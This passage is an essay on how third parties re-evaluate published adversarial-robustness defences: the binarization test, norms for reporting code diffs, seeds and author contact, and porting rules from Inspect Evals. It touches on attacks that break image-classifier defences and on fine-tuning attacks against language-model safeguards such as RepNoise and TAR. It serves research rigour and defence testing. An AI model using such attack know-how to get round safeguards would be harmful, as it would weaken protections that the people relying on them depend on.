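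By their own procedure, this result should hardly count as a pass. The attack's largest possible lead over random search was less than 25 percentage points, and they give no figure for how large the lead should be. It would be more accurate to call the test inconclusive for this defence because it was too easy, and to summarise the study as eleven failures, one wrong pass and one inconclusive result.

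### Four stronger attacks that failed

Four attacks broke their targets but failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues infer that these attacks could be improved, but the test may instead have been too hard. The evidence for each explanation differs among the four attacks.

The inference that a low score is a sign of a better attack is best supported for the defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The failing attack was one of AutoAttack's, presumably APGD, since FAB got a perfect score in the researchers' comparison. FAB left far less robust accuracy than APGD, so a better attack did exist.

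The attack on Zhang and Xu's defence, also from AutoAttack's collection, failed even though it had ten planted examples to find. This suggests the attack is weak, but the researchers may also have chosen ten because they had found the usual settings too hard for this model. They do not explain the choice.

For the defence by Shan and colleagues, the researchers say only that the score is a hint that a stronger attack has yet to be found. The perturbation ball was also smaller, with an ε of about 2.5 brightness steps instead of eight, and the attack had to deal with a detector. Either difference could have affected the score.

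Mixup inference is the most doubtful case. Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack could be improved, but it had already removed most of the defence's apparent benefit. Random changes in the features may have made the planted example unreliable, especially because the decision surface was so close to it. If so, the original attack's score on this defence was also too low, but the later break still shows that the original evaluation was wrong.

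### A later use of the test

Zhang and colleagues used the binarization test again on a defence called ensemble everything everywhere. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them with linear readouts at several layers of the network, and combines the readouts through an unusual voting rule. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of images in the binarization test. The researchers then wrote a stronger attack that, among other changes, replaced the voting rule with a plain average during the search. This attack lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

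The test's warning was correct, but its 60% cannot be compared with the scores from 2022. Zhang and colleagues describe retraining the final layer, but this defence has several readouts that could count as final. They say the tester should set the bias so that random search doesn't trivially succeed, but give neither their setting nor the random-search rate. They also don't report a score for their stronger attack, which would have shown that the test was passable. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the original study, so this is only partly an independent trial of the method.

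### What independent teams could settle

Despite these differences, there is good evidence that the evaluations by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues were inadequate. Their attacks scored far below the pass mark, while stronger attacks passed the test and broke the original models. The same reasoning applies to the other defences where a stronger attack passed, though the figures for them are less detailed. Because of the differences, however, we cannot rank the defences by test score or use the count of eleven in thirteen to estimate how often the test would catch flawed evaluations elsewhere.

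Nobody knows how much a verdict depends on who integrates the test. To find out, several teams could add the test to the same codebases from the same written instructions, without seeing one another's code. Each team would run the original attack and a stronger one, and report the random-search rate for every defence. The codebases should include less famous defences and some ordinary adversarially trained models, so that the teams could not simply guess the expected verdict.

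If the teams chose different settings but reached the same verdicts, those choices would matter little for a pass-or-fail test. If their verdicts differed, the teams could repeat the experiment at equal difficulty by adjusting every model until 400 random draws succeeded on, say, 10% of images. Any remaining disagreement would come from other parts of the integration, such as the choice of readout or how the attack receives its labels. Some models might never reach 10%, as Zhang and Wang's defence suggests, and the teams would have to report those as untestable by this method.

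The failure indicators from Pintor and colleagues could be used to cross-check gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues tried them on more than 15 models in three application domains. The indicators monitor the attack's search on the original model, so the position of a planted example cannot affect them. They would be most useful for mixup inference and the defences by Zhang and Xu and by Shan and colleagues, where no attack is known to have passed the binarization test.

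## What a third party should report

The 2022 paper on the binarization test does not report how often random search succeeded on each defence, or how much each repair to Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation contributed. These two facts would settle much of the argument about the paper. The usual norms did not oblige Zimmermann and colleagues to publish either. Those norms are mainly for people who build defences, submit papers or port benchmarks. Someone who edits another team's code and publishes a lower figure has to piece together guidance from all of them.

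### The 2019 checklist

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for people who build or review defences. They ask a defence's authors to state a precise threat model because, they argue, a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to release their full source code and the trained model they evaluated, because results for a different model may not be comparable with the paper's. The release should include installation instructions and a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a single input. Defence authors often care most about an efficient evaluation, whereas a critic needs something simple and correct to start from. Without the code, a critic has to reimplement the defence. Carlini and colleagues mention that when Athalye and colleagues tested defences from one 2018 conference, reimplementing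 them took five times as long as attacking them.

The advice on earlier work also applies to critics. Anyone who contradicts a published result should explain the difference, and anyone who compares defences should quote each one's accuracy under the strongest known attack. If a defence's authors claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should quote 80%. SABRE's authors did not do this when they compared their defence with ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken two months after its publication. According to Carlini, SABRE's authors knew about the break but did not mention it in their paper.

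A critic's attack is also new code and can be wrong. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who invents an attack to release its source code and test it on defences known to be weak or on models deliberately built to be weak. The binarization test is a systematic way to do the latter. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to report every hyperparameter and how they chose it, which helps readers judge how far the attack was adapted to the defence.

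They warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. Carlini later gave GPT-4 the checklist and images from SABRE's paper and asked what looked wrong. It identified two impossible results, but he had told it which part of the paper to look at. This is evidence that the checklist helps a reader recognise a problem, but it doesn't show that the checklist helps them find one.

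### Reused code, licences and "reproduced" results

NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2022 study, makes authors complete its own checklist. In that year's version, authors had to say whether they had supplied their code, explained their hyperparameters, reported error bars and described the computing resources they used. Those who built on existing code also had to say whether they had cited its creators, mentioned its licence and included anything new they had made.

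Zimmermann and colleagues answered that they had used the thirteen reference implementations, cited everyone who wrote them and included the original licences. They released the test and their modifications to each implementation. They answered "no" on error bars, giving standard practice in the field and their large sample as reasons. NeurIPS published the paper, so a "no" with a reason was evidently acceptable.

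The form had no question about how modified code differs from the original, so an author could complete it by uploading thirteen edited codebases with the right licence files and leaving readers to find the edits themselves.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes reproducing a result from replicating it. Another team reproduces a result if it confirms it using the authors' artefacts, such as their code and data, and replicates it if it confirms it without them. Rerunning an attack from the authors' repository is therefore an attempt to reproduce the result, while writing a port from the paper is an attempt to replicate it.

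A new test added to the authors' code measures something that the original paper never reported, so a tester should report its result separately from the rerun. It also matters whether a rerun or a port confirmed the defence, because a rerun repeats any bug in the authors' code and a port may not.

### Rules for porting language-model tests

Inspect Evals is a public library of tests for language models. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains it, and the UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute have contributed to it, according to the package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Volunteers ported some of the tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts in which five to ten engineers reimplemented evaluations from papers.

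Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to check that an implementation matches the original method and to compare its results with those of any reference implementation. Contributors should document any discrepancy and its cause. If a later change could affect results, they should raise the test's version number.

Under an older guide, Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, contributors should keep a dated log of each design decision, the reason for it and its effect on the evaluation. They should end with a table comparing their scores with the published ones, a summary of departures from the paper (such as a different prompt format or scoring rule) and, where feasible, an estimate of uncertainty. Under Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, reviewers also look for code adapted from elsewhere and check that an attributions file covers it.

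Small samples limit what these comparisons can prove. In an example from Inspect Evals' template *Make an Evaluation Report*, a port scores 0.600 where the paper reported 0.580, on 100 questions with a standard error of 0.049. Chance could easily explain that gap, but it could also explain a gap of eight points. Contributors may limit a run to $5 of computing per model, with a minimum of 20 questions. With 20 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a port's score could be off by 15 or even 20 points without anyone noticing.

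Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. Its maintainers explain in *About the Register* that they could not sustain quality and compatibility in a single package with more than 120 tests. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories, and each entry in the Inspect Evals Register points to one commit, a saved state of the code with a unique 40-character identifier. A reviewer notifies any maintainers named in an entry before adding or updating it. If the entry includes results, it also records which commit produced them, because the entry may now point to a newer one.

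Submissions no longer have to meet the older standards to be listed, and most quality checks now inform users instead of blocking a submission. So the library records more precisely which code produced a score, but requires less evidence that the code matches the paper. According to the UK AI Security Institute package page, the maintainers ask anyone who finds a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it. Evaluation Cards, a site that documents evaluations, also invites independent results and reports of discrepancies.

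Someone who re-evaluates a defence is disputing the published score, so a large gap between that score and their own may be the main finding. They therefore have to show that the gap came from a better test and not from their own mistake. This differs from porting a benchmark, where people normally treat the published score as correct and a gap as a sign of a mistake in the port.

### Eight things to report

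These eight items adapt the existing norms to that situation. Reporting each one would expose a kind of failure that has occurred in earlier re-evaluations or in the defences they tested.

1. The exact commit and checkpoint. SABRE had four releases and TAR had two checkpoints, so two testers could get different results and both be right. A checksum, a short code computed from the contents of a file, lets readers confirm that they have the same weights.

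2. The authors' result, rerun before any edit. If the published accuracy is 60% and the untouched code gives 45% on the tester's machine, something other than the new attack accounts for 15 points of any later drop. Old software libraries, a different checkpoint or a missing instruction could all be responsible.

3. The full diff, sorted into edits to the defence, the attack and the measurement. This exposes a changed defence, such as the substitute image-cleaning model in the test of PixelDefend. Carlini printed his code edits to SABRE in full, so a reader can check each in seconds. By contrast, SABRE's third release changed about 300 lines, of which he says only one mattered to his attack. Testers should put formatting changes and library updates in separate commits, where they can't hide such a line.

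4. Every setting that differs between defences, with the reason. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a defence failed because its authors' attack was weak or because the tester made the test harder. For the binarization test, the record should include the random-search rate and the number of draws behind it.

5. The effect of each change, if there were several. Two changes need four runs: with neither, with each alone and with both. Suppose accuracy is 60% with neither, 30% with a bug fixed, 58% with a longer search and 1% with both. A tester who adds the changes one at a time would credit the bug fix with 30 points if it came first and 57 if it came second. Running all four combinations shows that the longer search matters only after the bug is fixed. Ten changes would need 1,024 runs, so a tester with many changes may have to remove them from the final attack one at a time.

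6. Seeds, sample sizes and uncertainty. Qi and colleagues showed how much this matters when they reran the fine-tuning attacks on RepNoise and TAR with shuffled data and some of the new runs succeeded. A tester should report every run, including the failures, and the number of attempts allowed. If a language model judges the replies, its errors add to the uncertainty. In Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the maintainers suggest starting with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger judge to estimate those errors.

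7. The successful adversarial inputs, where release is safe. Anyone can then run the original defence on them and measure how far they are from the unaltered images. Such a check would quickly have exposed the bug that let images in one re-evaluation move up to ten times the permitted distance. Images need saving at full precision, since rounding to whole brightness levels can undo an attack.

8. Contact with the authors and their reply. This exposes misunderstandings, such as treating a deliberate design choice as a bug. Hu and colleagues, for example, told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the sign function out of their detector on purpose. The tester should say what they sent and when, and print the reply in full if the authors agree.

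Small altered photographs from CIFAR-10 are harmless to publish, but a prompt that gets a widely used model to give dangerous instructions can do harm. The maintainers of Inspect Evals ask contributors to consider whether prompts or data need access controls or redaction. A tester who withholds inputs can still send them to the developer and to an independent researcher, and publish a checksum of the file. If a dispute arises, any of them can use the checksum to show that the file has not changed.

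### The list applied to the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues

The table applies the list to what Zimmermann and colleagues published about their re-evaluation of the defence by Sarkar and colleagues.

| Item | Stated in the paper | Unstated in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Code and checkpoint | The authors' reference implementation, with their hyperparameters for the original evaluation | The commit and the source of the weights |
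| Rerun before any edit | The published accuracy, 60.15% | Whether a rerun gave the same figure |
| Diff | Modifications released with the code; the text names frozen batch-normalisation layers and 75 PGD steps instead of 20 | A list of all the edits, sorted by kind |
| Settings for this defence | The usual ones: 999 inner points, one boundary point, ε = 8/255 | The random-search rate |
| Effect of each change | Only the combined effect: test score from 0.04 to 1.0, accuracy to 1% or less | The effect of either change alone |
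| Seeds and uncertainty | 512 random images for the binarization test; no error bars, with the reason | The seeds, and the number of images behind the 1% |
| Adversarial inputs | Code for reproducing the results | Whether the images themselves are available |
| Contact with the authors | Nothing | Whether anyone wrote to them, and any reply |

The released code may supply some of the missing details, such as the seeds and the remaining edits, but a reader has to search for them. Most of the omissions do not weaken the conclusion. For example, no plausible choice of seed would raise a test score from 0.04 to 0.95.

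The missing details about batch normalisation matter more. A critic can usually settle any doubt by running the unmodified defence on the adversarial images. That check is less conclusive here because the original code kept computing new statistics from each batch, so it might mislabel an image in one batch and label it correctly in another. If the original success check also ran with unfrozen layers, freezing them changed the measured system as well as the attack. Freezing them is normal practice, so Zimmermann and colleagues made a reasonable choice. But the claim would be stronger if they had said which edits affected the final measurement, and if Sarkar and colleagues had confirmed that the frozen model was the one they meant to defend.

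### Waiting for authors and testing later fixes

None of these norms specifies how long a critic should wait for a reply. When SABRE's authors could not provide a trained CIFAR-10 model, Carlini published an attack on one he had trained himself. He stated this limitation in the paper and promised an update if they supplied the missing model. When they released a trained model three weeks later, he broke the new version and updated the paper within days.

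His approach makes the choice of deadline much less important, because a preprint is easy to correct. Waiting also carries a risk, since other researchers may build on the wrong figure in the meantime. A few weeks should be enough if the authors only have to run a file of adversarial images through their own model. They may need longer to find old weights or retrain a model. The critic can set a deadline in the first message and extend it if the authors are clearly working on an answer.

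If people already rely on the safeguard, the critic also has to give its developer time to protect them. That can justify waiting longer to publish, or publishing the attack's success rate before its method.

Results obtained after a fix are evidence about the fixed version. Carlini argues that research code should match the experiments in the paper and that authors should not make major changes to it afterwards. This is too strict if it discourages them from fixing real mistakes, but he is right that a major change creates a different system. Under the Inspect Evals Register's workable arrangement, whoever moves an entry to a new commit vouches for that version and should consider rerunning the evaluation if the test's behaviour has changed.

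For defences, this would make the authors responsible for evaluating their own fixes. A critic would test the version that was current when they first wrote to the authors, name that version in the paper and mention any later release. They could also test the later release, as Carlini did three times, but their first result would not depend on it.

### Who has to prove what

Zimmermann and colleagues put the burden of proof on the defence's authors. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask authors to try as hard as they can to break their own defence, because people easily persuade themselves that something they built works. This seems right for the original claim, since the authors chose to make it and know the system best.

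Critics have to support their claims too. A critic who says that an evaluation is flawed has to identify the flaw or show that its attack misses a known adversarial example. A critic who says that a defence is broken has to produce adversarial examples that work on the authors' system and stay within the threat model. Someone who says that their own defence beats another team's has to show that their copy of the rival is as strong as the original. SABRE did not meet this last requirement, because it reported results for a version of adversarial training far weaker than the usual one.

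If a new attack fails, the tester should report the attempt and its budget, but should not claim to have confirmed the defence's robustness. Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing defences. Publishing failed attempts would help readers distinguish defences that have survived serious attacks from those that nobody has tried to break.

### When the original figure cannot be reproduced

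A tester who can't reproduce the published figure should report how large the gap is and how much of it could be chance. Suppose the published accuracy is 60%, measured on 1,000 images. If the tester draws a different 1,000 from the same dataset, the two figures could easily differ by four percentage points. If the tester uses the same images and checkpoint, and the model is deterministic, only the attack's randomness should matter. Croce and colleagues found that this randomness changes AutoAttack's result by a few hundredths of a point, so even a one-point gap on the same images would need an explanation.

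The tester should next ask the authors for their commit, library versions and weights. If the rerun still differs from the published result, the tester should measure every later change from the rerun. For example, if the paper reports 60%, the rerun gives 50% and an edited attack leaves 20%, the edit accounts for 30 points. The tester should report the other 10 as unexplained instead of attributing all 40 to the new attack.

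If the code doesn't run, as happened with many of the image defences that Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried for *AutoAdvExBench*, the tester has learned little about the defence. The tester can still port the code, but should report any result as applying to the port.

Sometimes the code runs but gives a figure that contradicts the paper's. Carlini concluded that SABRE's fourth release could not be the code used in the original experiments, because it did not reproduce the published accuracy on CIFAR-10. Breaking that release did not prove that the lost original would also have failed. But without a working system that reproduces the published figure, other researchers have no reason to rely on that figure, and the authors need to supply the original code and weights or withdraw it.
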